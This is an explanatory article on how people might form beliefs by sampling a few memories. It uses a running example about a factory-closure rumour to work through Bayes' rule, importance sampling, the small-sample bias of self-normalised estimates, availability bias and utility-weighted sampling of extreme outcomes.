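# Resource-rational belief updating and bias from small samples of memory

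## How beliefs can be updated from a few remembered examples

In resource-rational theories of belief, which come from cognitive science, deciding whether to believe something is a probability problem that nobody has the time or computing power to solve exactly. On one influential account, people instead recall or imagine a few relevant cases and judge by those. If this account is right, it could explain why everyday judgment is often good but fails in systematic ways, for instance when vivid or often-repeated cases come to mind more often than they should.

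The yardstick for judgments of this kind is Bayes' rule, a theorem that fixes how far a piece of evidence ought to move a belief. Let h stand for a hypothesis and d for some newly observed data. The prior probability P(h) is the degree of belief in h before the data come in, and the likelihood P(d | h) is the probability of observing d if h were true. The posterior probability, the degree of belief after the data, is

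P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) · P(h′)

with the sum in the denominator running over all the hypotheses in play. An example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is someone who looks out of the window in summer and sees grey clouds. Sunny days are common but seldom look like that. A forest fire would account for the clouds well, but forest fires are rare. Rain comes out ahead because it does respectably on both counts, and the two counts multiply.

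Suppose a neighbour passes on a doubtful rumour that a local factory is about to close. The listener's prior probability for the closure is 0.2, and the neighbour would pass on the rumour with probability 0.6 if the factory were closing and 0.2 if it were not. The posterior is (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12/0.28, or about 0.43. A second informant, equally reliable and with a separate source, would raise it to about 0.69. But if the neighbour merely repeats the remark the next morning, and was equally likely to repeat it whether or not the factory was closing, the belief should stay at 0.43.

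People do not follow this arithmetic very closely. According to the encyclopedia's history of the subject, experimenters in the 1960s found that people revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes but too slowly, a pattern they called conservatism. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a more serious departure from the theory, in which people could focus on the evidence in front of them and fail to combine it with the base rate, the prior frequency of the thing in question.

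### Replacing the sum with a few draws

The factory example had two hypotheses and gave their likelihoods, so the denominator had two terms. In real life the likelihoods depend on further unknowns, such as where the neighbour got the story, whether he has a grudge against the owners, and whether he can tell a closure from a summer shutdown. Twenty yes-or-no unknowns make over a million combinations, and an exact calculation needs a probability for each. If the unknowns vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral, which often can't be solved in practice. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) describes this as a serious challenge to Bayesian theories of the mind. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu and colleagues, 2023) points out that exact computation is often impossible for any real mechanism, not just brains. Computer scientists and statisticians have therefore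 had to find general-purpose approximations.

One such approximation is the Monte Carlo method, which draws cases at random and averages over them. Let p be the target distribution, the one the judgment ought to reflect, such as how often events really occur, and let f be any quantity of interest. With a sample size of N,

average of f under p ≈ (1/N) · Σ f(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from p.

When f is 1 for cases in which an event happens and 0 for the rest, the right-hand side is the proportion of draws in which it happened. A listener who wonders how often factory rumours come true could recall ten of them and count how many did. If the true proportion is r, the typical error of this estimate is √(r(1 − r)/N). For r = 0.2, that is about 0.13 with ten draws and 0.04 with a hundred. The error does not depend on the number of possibilities, so sampling stays workable even when there are too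 many to enumerate. But accuracy improves slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many draws.

In *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain*, Chater and colleagues (2020) hypothesize that the brain approximates probability calculations by drawing samples from memory or mental simulation, without representing probabilities or calculating with them.

### Correcting for what comes to mind

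The Monte Carlo formula assumes that the draws come from p, but draws from memory may not. Rumours that came true made the front page, while those that didn't left little to remember. The distribution that the draws come from is called the proposal distribution, q. For a person relying on memory, q describes how easily each item comes to mind. It can differ from p because of salience, which is anything other than relevance that makes an item easier to recall, such as emotion, repetition or recency.

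Importance sampling is the statistician's repair. It estimates an average under p with draws from q, and gives each draw an importance weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

which falls below one for items that come to mind too easily and rises above one for items that come to mind too rarely. In the version that Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) use in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, the weighted total is then divided by the sum of the weights, giving a self-normalised estimate:

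Σ w(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ).

Suppose that 20 per cent of rumours come true, but that true ones make up half of what a person recalls. Dividing each kind's actual share by its share of memories gives a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a recalled true rumour and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a false one. A person who recalls five of each and simply counts them would estimate that half of all rumours come true. Weighting the memories gives the correct rate, 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. The simple count is too high because it assumes that people recall true and false rumours in proportion to how often they occur.

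Statisticians separate two sorts of error in an estimate. Write Ê for the estimate and E[·] for the average over many repetitions of the whole exercise of drawing and judging. The bias is how far the estimate misses on average,

bias = E[Ê] − true value,

and the variance is how widely it scatters around its own average,

variance = E[(Ê − E[Ê])²].

The average squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance. An estimate from ten fair draws has no bias but a good deal of variance. One person may recall no true rumours and another four, but the estimates of many such people would be right on average. The uncorrected estimate from lopsided memory has a bias of 0.3, and recalling more rumours only makes the person surer of 0.5. The self-normalised estimate also has some bias when N is small, because the sum of the weights depends on which rumours are drawn, but this bias shrinks as N grows.

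### Exemplar memory as an importance sampler

This method helps only if the weights are easier to compute than the original sum. In *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference*, Shi, Griffiths, Feldman and Sanborn (2010) showed that exemplar models, already familiar in psychology, can do this calculation. In these models, people store individual instances rather than an abstract rule. A new observation activates each stored instance in proportion to its similarity, and the response is an average of the information attached to the instances, weighted by activation. For example, someone unsure whether an animal is a dog relies mostly on the labels of the remembered animals that most resemble it.

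To see the connection, let the target be the posterior and let the draws come from the prior. The importance weight of a remembered case x, given an observation d, is

P(x | d) / P(x) = P(d | x) / P(d).

The denominator of Bayes' rule, P(d), is the same for every x, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. Each memory then counts in proportion to its likelihood, or how well it would account for the present observation, without enumerating every possible x. An exemplar model performs this calculation if its stored examples are a random sample from the prior and similarity is proportional to the likelihood. The first condition would hold if memory stored events at the rate they occurred in the world. Shi and colleagues extend the scheme from stored examples to stored hypotheses, where activation depends on how well each hypothesis explains the data.

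They then ran simulations to find out how many exemplars the scheme needs. One simulated the perceptual magnet effect, in which listeners hear vowels near the centre of a category as more alike than equally spaced vowels near its edge. They compared the results with data from an earlier experiment in which 18 English speakers told apart pairs from a series of 13 evenly spaced sounds. Ten exemplars were enough to reproduce the shrinking of perceived distances around the category centres, and fifty closely matched the pooled data. In another simulation, of how people generalise a property from one object to another, samples of 20 and 100 hypotheses came reasonably near the exact solution. A small store of examples can therefore be enough, but the simulations don't show whether listeners really consult ten or fifty memories, because a listener who somehow computed the exact answer would produce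 much the same pattern.

The scheme does badly when the data support values that the prior made improbable. Hardly any remembered cases then lie near those values, so one or two of them get nearly all the weight, and the answer varies widely depending on which cases happen to be drawn. Shi and colleagues therefore expect the scheme to work best when data are few or noisy.

Salience makes a different kind of trouble, because it breaks the first condition. Weighting by likelihood corrects for the difference between prior and posterior. It does nothing about a difference between the prior and what memory serves up. If cases come to mind according to some other q, the full weight is proportional to

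P(d | x) · P(x) / q(x),

and similarity supplies only the first factor. Modellers can assume the problem away. In *Are we really Bayesian?* (2024), a study in which participants worked out a coin's location from splashes, the exemplar model draws 5 or 20 cases at random from all the coin positions in the learning phase. That is sensible for coins on a screen. With car crashes or newspaper headlines, a person would need some way of telling that a memory had come too easily.

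Shi and colleagues note that a lopsided proposal distribution q, if well chosen, can give estimates with less variance than fair draws would. Lieder and colleagues build on this to argue for recalling extreme outcomes disproportionately often.

### Counting the cost of a draw

Resource-rational analysis is a method for deriving what a mind should do when thinking uses time and mental resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic as the one that maximises the expected value of the resulting judgment minus the expected cost of the time and mental resources used. The researcher first describes the problem that a mental ability solves, then posits which operations the mind has available and how much time and mental resources each uses. The researcher then derives the algorithm with the best trade-off, checks its predictions against data, and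 revises the assumptions where the predictions fail. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, learning and development have already mostly solved this optimisation problem, so people don't have to solve it in their heads. They also say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and critics dispute how much such derivations explain.

If the squared error of a judgment based on N draws from memory averages σ²/N, and each draw adds a penalty c on the same scale, the total σ²/N + cN is smallest at N = σ/√c. With σ² = 0.16, the figure for the rumours, and c = 0.0016, the best sample size is ten. Beyond that, another draw adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error. Very small samples might also explain probability matching, in which people give each answer about as often as it is correct, even though always giving the most likely answer would score better. A person who recalled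 a single case each time and gave the answer it suggested would behave this way.

### Two errors in need of an explanation

Availability bias is the overestimation of the probability of events that come to mind easily. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, traced it to a heuristic: people judge how common something is by how easily instances come to mind. This works well as long as instances are easy to recall because they are common. In one experiment, people heard lists of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. They recalled on average 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. A separate group judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of the 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Famous names made up 59 per cent of the names recalled but 49 per cent of the list, so anyone who treated their memories as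 a fair sample would have made the same mistake. But Tversky and Kahneman thought people could also make such judgments by sensing how easy recall would be, without recalling any names, so the result does not establish that people sampled from memory.

Their other well-known finding concerned five consonants that appear more often as the third letter of English words than as the first. Of 152 people, 105 thought the first position was more likely for most of these letters. FORRT's *Availability* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists a successful 2016 replication with about 2,900 participants. Because all five letters are more common in the third position, a general bias towards answering "first", whatever its cause, would produce the same error.

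The evidence is weaker for a common textbook example, that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes, because the news makes the dramatic ones easy to recall. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 study behind this claim and two later studies that also measured media coverage. Coverage favoured dramatic deaths in all three, but people's judgments were reliably distorted only in the original. Further analyses suggested that people relied on deaths in their own social circles rather than those in the news, which would mean that they take some account of where a memory comes from.

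The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. In an exposure phase, participants encounter a set of statements, usually ones whose truth they are unlikely to know. In a later test phase, they rate the truth of these statements mixed with new ones. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the difference at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. In the first demonstration, by Hasher and colleagues, repetition raised the ratings of both true and false statements (*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, 2026). When an experimenter repeats statements without regard to their truth, the repetition should not change participants'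 beliefs, just as the neighbour's second remark about the factory should not have changed the listener's.

On a sampling account, fame or repetition changes which examples come to people's minds, and so changes what they believe. This leaves open whether errors come from having few samples, from which items get sampled, or from failing to correct for either.

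## When a small weighted sample gives a biased answer

A person who recalls only a few memories, and recalls vivid ones too often, can still be right on average. Whether their judgment is biased depends on how they combine those memories and what they then do with the result.

Suppose someone is judging the claim that the factory will close, and has a hundred memories that bear on it. Twenty support the claim and eighty oppose it. The person wants to estimate the supporting share of the evidence, which is 0.2. But each supporting memory is four times as salient as an opposing one, and so four times as likely to be drawn, which means that half of all draws turn up a supporting memory on average. The target distribution p therefore gives supporting memories a probability of 0.2, while the proposal distribution q gives them 0.5. The importance weights are the same as for the rumours, 0.4 for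 a supporting memory and 1.6 for an opposing one. Let f be 1 for a supporting memory and 0 for an opposing one, and let the draws be independent, so that the same memory can come up twice.

The supporting share is a crude measure of belief, because Bayes' rule also uses likelihoods, which measure how well each hypothesis explains the evidence. We use the share here to keep the arithmetic simple and add likelihoods later.

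### Dividing by the number of draws

The most direct way to use the weights is to add up w(x) · f(x) over the draws and divide by N. This is ordinary importance sampling, and with correct weights it is unbiased at every N. The proof takes two lines:

E[(1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x)

= Σ p(x) · f(x), which is the average of f under p.

Every draw has the same expected value, so averaging N draws doesn't change it, and N drops out by the end of the first line. This leaves a sum over all possible memories, with each term multiplied by that memory's chance q(x) of coming to mind. This q(x) cancels the q(x) in the weight. Owen (2018) gives the same proof in a set of lecture slides, *Monte Carlo*, on the condition that q is above zero wherever p · f is not zero.

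In the example, a supporting memory contributes 0.4 to the sum and an opposing memory contributes nothing, so someone who recalls a single memory answers 0.4 or 0 with equal chance. These answers average to the correct value, 0.2. With N draws, the variance of the estimate is 0.04/N, compared with 0.16/N for fair draws, so four weighted draws are as accurate as sixteen fair ones. Here the extra salience of the supporting memories helps, as Shi and colleagues said a well-chosen q could.

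However, this method can give an impossible answer. If the same person estimates the opposing share in the same way, a single opposing memory gives an estimate of 1.6, or 160 per cent. The two estimates add up to 1 on average, but not in any one attempt.

The formula also requires information that the person is unlikely to have. Someone might know that supporting memories come to mind four times as easily as opposing ones, and so give them weights of 1/4 and 1. To get the weights the formula needs, 0.4 and 1.6, the person has to multiply these by the average salience of the evidence, which is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. But calculating that average requires the 0.2 that the person is trying to estimate.

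### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The self-normalised estimate avoids both problems by dividing by the total weight of the recalled memories instead of by N. Any constant that multiplies all the weights then cancels, so weights of 1/4 and 1 give the same estimate as 0.4 and 1.6, and the memories' shares of the total weight always add up to 1. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, say that this version is usually used because the constant is missing. However, the estimate is biased when N is small.

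With one draw, the estimate is w · f / w, which equals f. The weight cancels because it only sets how much one memory counts relative to the others, and there are no others. The person answers 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the average answer is 0.50. *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026), a machine-learning paper, points out that a self-normalised estimate from a single draw keeps all the selection bias of an unweighted one. A person who recalls only one memory therefore gives the same answer whether or not they know the correct weights.

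With two draws, the person recalls two supporting memories a quarter of the time and answers 1. They recall two opposing memories equally often and answer 0. In the remaining half of cases they recall one of each and answer 0.4/(0.4 + 1.6) = 0.2, which is correct. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. Repeating the exercise for larger samples gives these average answers:

| Number of draws (N) | Ordinary estimate | Self-normalised estimate | Uncorrected count |
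|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The self-normalised estimate is biased because its numerator and denominator depend on the same draws. Its error is the average of w · (f − 0.2) divided by the average of w. The numerator is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for two supporting memories and 1.6 × (−0.2) = −0.32 for two opposing ones, so the errors would cancel if both were divided by the same number. But the supporting pair has an average weight of 0.4, which makes its error 0.8, and the opposing pair has an average weight of 1.6, which makes its error −0.2. Samples that err towards the salient side have smaller average weights, and dividing by a smaller weight makes their error larger.

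Statisticians have a general approximation for this bias:

bias ≈ (1/N) · Σ (p(x)²/q(x)) · (E[f] − f(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible memories and E[f] is the true average under p. The last factor is how far a memory's value lies below the true average. It is 0.2 for an opposing memory and −0.8 for a supporting one. The factor p²/q equals q · w², the chance of recalling the memory times the square of its weight. The weight comes in twice because it appears both above and below the line. This factor is largest for memories that make up much of the evidence but seldom come to mind. The factor 1/N is there because the top and bottom of the fraction both settle down as the draws accumulate, and so have less room to vary together.

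For the example, the opposing memories contribute (0.64/0.5) × 0.2 = 0.256 and the supporting ones (0.04/0.5) × (−0.8) = −0.064, so the bias is about 0.192/N. Deligiannidis and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the weights, N times the bias tends to this sum as N grows. The formula is less accurate when N is small. At N = 10 it gives 0.019, where the true bias is 0.022, but at N = 2 it gives 0.096, where the true bias is 0.15, and so misses about a third of it. This matters for psychology, where the samples of interest may be tiny. In *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018) use the formula to work out what a person should recall when they have time for very few samples, and run their simulations with two.

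When there are only two kinds of memory, the formula reduces to r(1 − r) · (w₀ − w₁)/N, where r is the true supporting share, w₁ is the weight of a supporting memory and w₀ is the weight of an opposing one. The bias is towards whichever kind is more salient, and it is zero if both are equally salient. More generally, there is no bias at any N if salience is independent of which side a memory supports. A person may recall emotional episodes far too often, but the estimate is still right on average if these episodes are equally common among supporting and opposing memories.

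With three draws, half of all attempts give an answer below the truth, either 0 or 0.11, and three in eight give 0.33. In the remaining one in eight, all three memories support the claim and the answer is 1. Without these attempts there would be no upward bias. A person who draws three supporting memories may know well that such memories come too easily, but has no opposing memories to weigh against them.

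This makes rare and vivid events bias the answer much more than the 1/N formula suggests. Suppose supporting memories are 1 per cent of the evidence but 99 times as salient, so that each draw is again supporting half the time. With five draws, the average answer is 0.044, over four times the true share, while the formula predicts 0.014. Most of the difference comes from the one attempt in 32 in which all five draws are supporting memories.

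The raw number of draws is not always a good guide either. Owen uses the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative. Ten draws from the 20 per cent example, five of each kind, have an effective sample size of about seven. Owen also gives an example of estimating the chance that a software project badly overruns. There, 10,000 draws from a poorly chosen q had an effective sample size of 4.9, and a single draw had 43 per cent of the total weight.

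A person with no salience problem can produce the same numbers. In the exemplar model of Shi and colleagues, people draw hypotheses from the prior and weight them by the likelihood of the evidence. Suppose the prior probability of a claim is 0.5 and new evidence is four times as likely if the claim is false, so the posterior is 0.2. A person using this method would give average estimates of 0.50, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.25 with one, two, three and five draws. With more than one draw, they would on average revise in the right direction but not far enough, which resembles the conservatism that experimenters found in the 1960s. A small-sample bias may therefore arise only because the person's prior was far from the right answer, even if vivid memories played no part.

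Statisticians can remove most of this bias without taking more draws. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) describes the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each observation left out in turn and uses the results to cancel the part of the bias that shrinks as 1/N. With samples of two, it lowers the average estimate in the example from 0.35 to 0.20. But a person who had recalled one memory of each kind would get 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, which can't be a probability.

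For a single judgment, bias is seldom the main problem. Squared bias falls as 1/N², as Lieder and colleagues note, while variance falls only as 1/N. At N = 10 in the example, squared bias makes up about 3 per cent of the average squared error, and variance makes up the rest. Deligiannidis and colleagues add that a bias which is negligible in one estimate can become the main problem when further calculations use many such estimates. For example, averaging the answers of a thousand participants removes nearly all the variance but none of the bias, so a bias too small to matter for any one participant can still show up clearly in an experiment's results.

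### Counting without weights

A person who makes no correction simply counts, and has the same bias of 0.3 as the one who counted remembered rumours. In general, the bias of a count is

Σ (q(x) − p(x)) · f(x),

which does not contain N. With a hundred draws, the standard deviation of the answers is 0.05, so the true share lies six standard deviations below the average answer. People who thought for longer would agree with one another more closely, and all be wrong.

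The size of the error depends on how much more common vivid memories are on one side than on the other. If they were equally common on both, the uncorrected count would be unbiased. We therefore can't predict people's beliefs from the claim that they overuse vivid memories unless we also know which side those memories favour.

A self-normalised estimate and an uncorrected count give the same results at N = 1 but differ more as N grows. To tell them apart in an experiment, a researcher would have to vary how many memories people draw, or know that number from another source. An average of 0.50 would be strong evidence that people use an uncorrected count if they had recalled twenty memories, but no evidence of it if they had recalled only one.

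### Where the weights would come from

A person may also use weights that are somewhat wrong. With self-normalising, they don't need to know p and q in full, but they still need the ratio between them up to a constant. In the example, this means knowing that supporting memories are four times as salient. They can't learn that figure from recall alone. If they recall the two sides equally often, 20 per cent of the evidence could be supporting and four times as salient, a third could be supporting and twice as salient, or the evidence could be evenly split and equally salient. Further recall can't distinguish these possibilities. The person needs outside information, such as an official count, or a recollection of having heard the same story four times from the same source.

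If a person believes that supporting memories are s times as salient as the others, and weights them by 1/s, the self-normalised estimate tends to 1/(1 + s) as N grows. The right value, s = 4, gives 0.20. Assuming a ratio of 2 corrects too little and gives 0.33, while assuming a ratio of 8 corrects too much and gives 0.11. Increasing N does not remove these errors.

Statisticians have the same problem when they reweight surveys. According to *Moving toward best practice when using propensity score weighting* (2025), if the model of who received a treatment is wrong, some weighted estimates can describe a shifted population that generally has no useful interpretation. In *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias*, the standard correction likewise does not remove an error in the target, and that error can come to outweigh the sampling noise as the sample grows. For the person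 who assumes a ratio of 2, this happens at about eleven draws. With fewer draws, the scatter of the answers hides the mistake.

In the model of Lieder and colleagues, a person can weight a remembered outcome without knowing how often it occurs. The model assumes that outcomes are salient because their values are extreme, and that the person can sense how extreme an outcome is on recalling it. Dividing by that extremity gives the weight, although Lieder and colleagues describe such weights as only partly correcting for the uneven recall. This solution depends on the person being able to tell from the memory what made it salient. People can recognise that a crash was terrifying, but it is less obvious how they would tell that a dull sentence came to mind because they had read it three times.

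Weighting cannot correct for memories that never come to mind. Heinzel and Vitale (2025) write in *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference* that "you cannot re-weight a distribution outside its domain." *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves that the bias of the ordinary estimate equals the negative of the missing items' contribution to the true average. If the true share of supporting memories were 0.2 and half of them could never be recalled, the ordinary estimate of that share would average 0.1.

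The two weighted estimates differ when the lost memories are opposing ones. Suppose that a quarter of these are irretrievable, perhaps because they concern days on which nothing happened at the factory. The ordinary estimate of the supporting share remains unbiased, since the lost memories would have added zero to the sum. The self-normalised estimate is missing them from its denominator, so it tends to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25 rather than the true 0.2. Owen points out that, in general, self-normalising requires q to be above zero wherever p is, even where f is zero. Forgotten uneventful days can therefore raise a person's belief in a claim however many memories they sample, even if they weight everything they do remember perfectly.

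### From an unbiased likelihood to a biased posterior

So far the estimated share has been the final answer, but in Bayes' rule the estimate may be only one input. A likelihood can be an average over cases, which a person may have to estimate from memory. Even if that estimate is unbiased, the posterior calculated from it can be biased.

Suppose the person has seen lorries taking machinery out of the factory, and beforehand thought it equally likely that the factory was closing or that the owners were refitting it. The person knows that the probability of seeing this during a refit is 0.2. The true probability for a closure is also 0.2, but the person has to estimate it from remembered closures. One in five of these involved lorries, and those were four times as salient as the others. With correct weights and division by N, four draws give an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of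 0.1. For simplicity, we assume the estimate is either 0.1 or 0.3 with equal chance, which gives the same mean and standard deviation.

The posterior probability of a refit is 0.2/(0.2 + estimate), which is 0.67 if the estimate is 0.1 and 0.40 if it is 0.3. The average is 0.53, whereas exact likelihoods would give 0.50. The average for closure is therefore 0.47. With the full range of results that four draws can produce, instead of the two simplified ones, the average for a refit is 0.54.

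Underestimating the closure likelihood by 0.1 raises the probability of a refit by 0.17, while overestimating it by the same amount lowers that probability by only 0.10. The estimate also appears in the denominator of Bayes' rule, so an overestimate makes the denominator larger too, which limits the error. Heinzel and Vitale, who study how to infer the population of black holes and neutron stars from gravitational waves, find the same pattern in general. Averaged over many repetitions, the posterior is too low where the likelihood estimate is noisy and too high where it is precise. If the person estimated both likelihoods with the same amount of noise, the effect would cancel in this example and the average probability of a refit would be 0.50.

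The bias follows from Jensen's inequality. When a curve bends upwards, as 0.2/(0.2 + x) does, the average of its values at several points is higher than its value at their average. The self-normalised estimate is biased for the same reason, since it also divides one uncertain quantity by another. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that when an outer average depends on a curved function of inner estimates, taking more outer samples is generally not enough, and the number of inner samples has to grow as well. Here the outer average is over people and the inner one is over each person's memories. Polling a million people who each draw four memories would still give an average near 0.54. If each drew sixteen, the bias would fall from nearly 0.04 to about 0.01.

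Rainforth and colleagues also show that the bias disappears when the outer calculation is linear in the inner estimate. Suppose the experimenter asks for the odds of closure against a refit instead of a probability. With even priors, the odds are the estimate divided by 0.2, so they come out at 0.5 or 1.5 and average 1, which is correct. The same people with the same memories are therefore unbiased when they report odds, even though they are biased when they report probabilities.

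Using one noisy estimate several times increases the bias. If the person sees lorries on two separate days, and the two sightings are independent under either explanation, the estimated closure likelihood is the square of the one-day estimate. The posterior for a refit is then 0.80 or 0.31, and averages 0.55. The squared estimate is also biased, averaging 0.05 instead of 0.04. Heinzel and Vitale give an extreme example in which the true answer is 1 and the calculation raises a sampled estimate to the power of −100. By their approximation, the average result is still about 5.4 when each estimate uses a thousand draws.

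In the factory example, this bias is small compared with the bias from failing to correct for salience. A person who simply counted remembered closures would put the likelihood of lorries near 0.5, and the posterior for closure would settle at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71 however many cases they recalled. Noise in the estimate biases the posterior against closure, while the uncorrected salience of the lorries biases it towards closure.

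| What the person does with the memories | Average answer in the example | Direction of bias | Do more samples help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies correct weights and divides by N | 0.20 at every N (truth 0.20) | None | They reduce scatter; there is no bias to remove |
| Applies correct weights and divides by their sum | 0.50 at N = 1, 0.25 at N = 5 (truth 0.20) | Towards the more salient side | Yes, the bias shrinks roughly as 1/N |
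| Counts without weights | 0.50 at every N (truth 0.20) | Towards the more salient side | No |
| Puts an unbiased likelihood estimate into Bayes' rule | 0.47 for closure (truth 0.50) | Against the hypothesis with the noisier likelihood | Yes, if each likelihood estimate uses more draws |

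## The case for recalling extreme events too often

In the factory examples, a person had to correct for salience. Lieder and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that when someone must decide after considering only a few possible outcomes, extreme outcomes should come to mind more often than they occur. If memory works this way, availability bias is a side effect of a system that helps people decide well in little time.

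### Deriving the best proposal distribution

Utility, written u(x), is a number for how good or bad an outcome x would be for the person deciding. The expected utility of an action, E[u], is the average of u under the target distribution p. Suppose a person estimates it with the self-normalised formula, using N draws from a proposal distribution q. The variance of the estimate is roughly

(1/N) · Σ (p(x)²/q(x)) · (u(x) − E[u])².

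Lieder and colleagues look for the q that makes this as small as possible. The values of q must add up to 1, so making one outcome easier to recall makes others harder to recall. Raising q(x) slightly lowers the sum at a rate of p(x)² · (u(x) − E[u])²/q(x)². At the best q this rate is the same for every outcome. If it weren't, moving some probability from an outcome with a low rate to one with a high rate would reduce the variance further. Setting the rate equal to a constant and taking square roots gives

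q(x) ∝ p(x) · |u(x) − E[u]|,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Recalling outcomes at these rates is called utility-weighted sampling. Each outcome comes to mind according to its probability times its distance from the average, so very good and very bad outcomes come up too often and ordinary ones too rarely.

The same rule applies to quantities other than utility. In the example where 20 per cent of memories supported the claim, a supporting memory lies 0.8 from the average and an opposing one 0.2. Multiplying each distance by that side's share of the memories gives 0.16 for both, so half of all draws should be supporting memories. The fourfold salience in that example is therefore optimal for large samples, with a variance of about 0.10/N, compared with 0.16/N for fair draws.

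The rule is circular because it uses the expected utility that the person is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest that the brain uses a reference point instead, such as the average result of similar past decisions, or zero if there is no reason to expect either a gain or a loss. With a reference point of zero, weighting each outcome by 1/|u| turns every gain into 1 and every loss into −1. Someone who only has to decide whether to act can therefore count the gains and losses that come to mind and act if there are more gains.

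### Russian roulette and the one-in-a-million disaster

Lieder and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an invitation to play Russian roulette. The player survives with probability 5/6 and gets a thrill worth 1 unit of utility, or dies with probability 1/6, at a utility of −10⁹. Anyone who considers death at all will refuse. N fair draws miss it with probability (5/6)ᴺ, so a person needs 51 of them to refuse at least 99.99 per cent of the time. With utility-weighted sampling, the chance that a draw is death is

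(1/6 × 10⁹) / (5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 10⁹),

which is well above 0.9999, so a single draw is enough.

Many everyday risks are much smaller. Riding a motorcycle without a helmet might carry a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster with utility −10⁹, while every other outcome lies between −1 and 1. The expected utility is about −1,000, so the rider should wear the helmet. But a person would need almost 700,000 fair draws for an even chance of considering the disaster. Utility-weighted sampling draws outcomes in proportion to their probability times their extremity, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000 for the disaster and at most 1 for all the other outcomes together. A single draw will therefore be the disaster more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

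Minimising variance doesn't explain why one draw works so well, because the derivation left out squared bias, which is large when there are few draws. In the roulette case, a single draw from q almost always gives an estimate of −10⁹, which is six times the true expected utility. Its squared error is five times the average for a single fair draw. In the factory example, one draw has an average squared error of 0.34 under the supposedly best q and 0.16 under fair sampling, and fair sampling is more accurate until N reaches eight.

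What one draw gets right is the sign, and the tally shows why. With a reference point of zero, the chance that a draw is a gain minus the chance that it is a loss equals

E[u] / E[|u|].

When outcomes are recalled in proportion to their probability times the size of the gain or loss, gains come to mind more often than losses if the action is worth taking, and less often if it isn't. Each draw is therefore more likely than not to favour the right decision, however few there are. This isn't true of fair draws, which follow probability alone, when the decision depends on a rare event. In another example from Lieder and colleagues, a person chooses between a sure dollar and a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning $99 and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1. The ticket is worth $9 on average. Compared with the sure dollar, a win is $98 better and a loss $2 worse. Multiplying these differences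 by their probabilities gives 9.8 and 1.8, so the win is recalled in 9.8/(9.8 + 1.8), or 84 per cent, of draws. With two draws and a coin toss to settle ties, the person takes the ticket 84 per cent of the time. Two fair draws would include a win only 19 per cent of the time, and otherwise the person would keep the dollar.

The argument for recalling extreme events too often is stronger for choices than for beliefs. Lieder and colleagues write that limited minds should give up some accuracy in their beliefs to choose better actions.

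### Adjusting recall to the time available

Nobandegani and colleagues try to repair the derivation for small samples. They keep the squared bias in the calculation and minimise an upper limit on the average squared error. Writing d for the distance |u(x) − E[u]|, their result can be rearranged as

q(x) ∝ p(x) · √(d² + d/√N).

As the number of draws N grows, the second term under the root shrinks toward zero and the formula approaches utility-weighted sampling. With fewer draws, outcomes close to the average get a larger share of recall. If two equally probable outcomes lie 1 and 100 units from the average, utility-weighted sampling recalls the extreme one 100 times as often as the mild one. In the variant, the ratio is about 71 with one draw, 82 with four and 95 with a hundred. Nobandegani and colleagues call the model metacognitive because the person in it chooses how to sample based on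 how many draws they will have time for.

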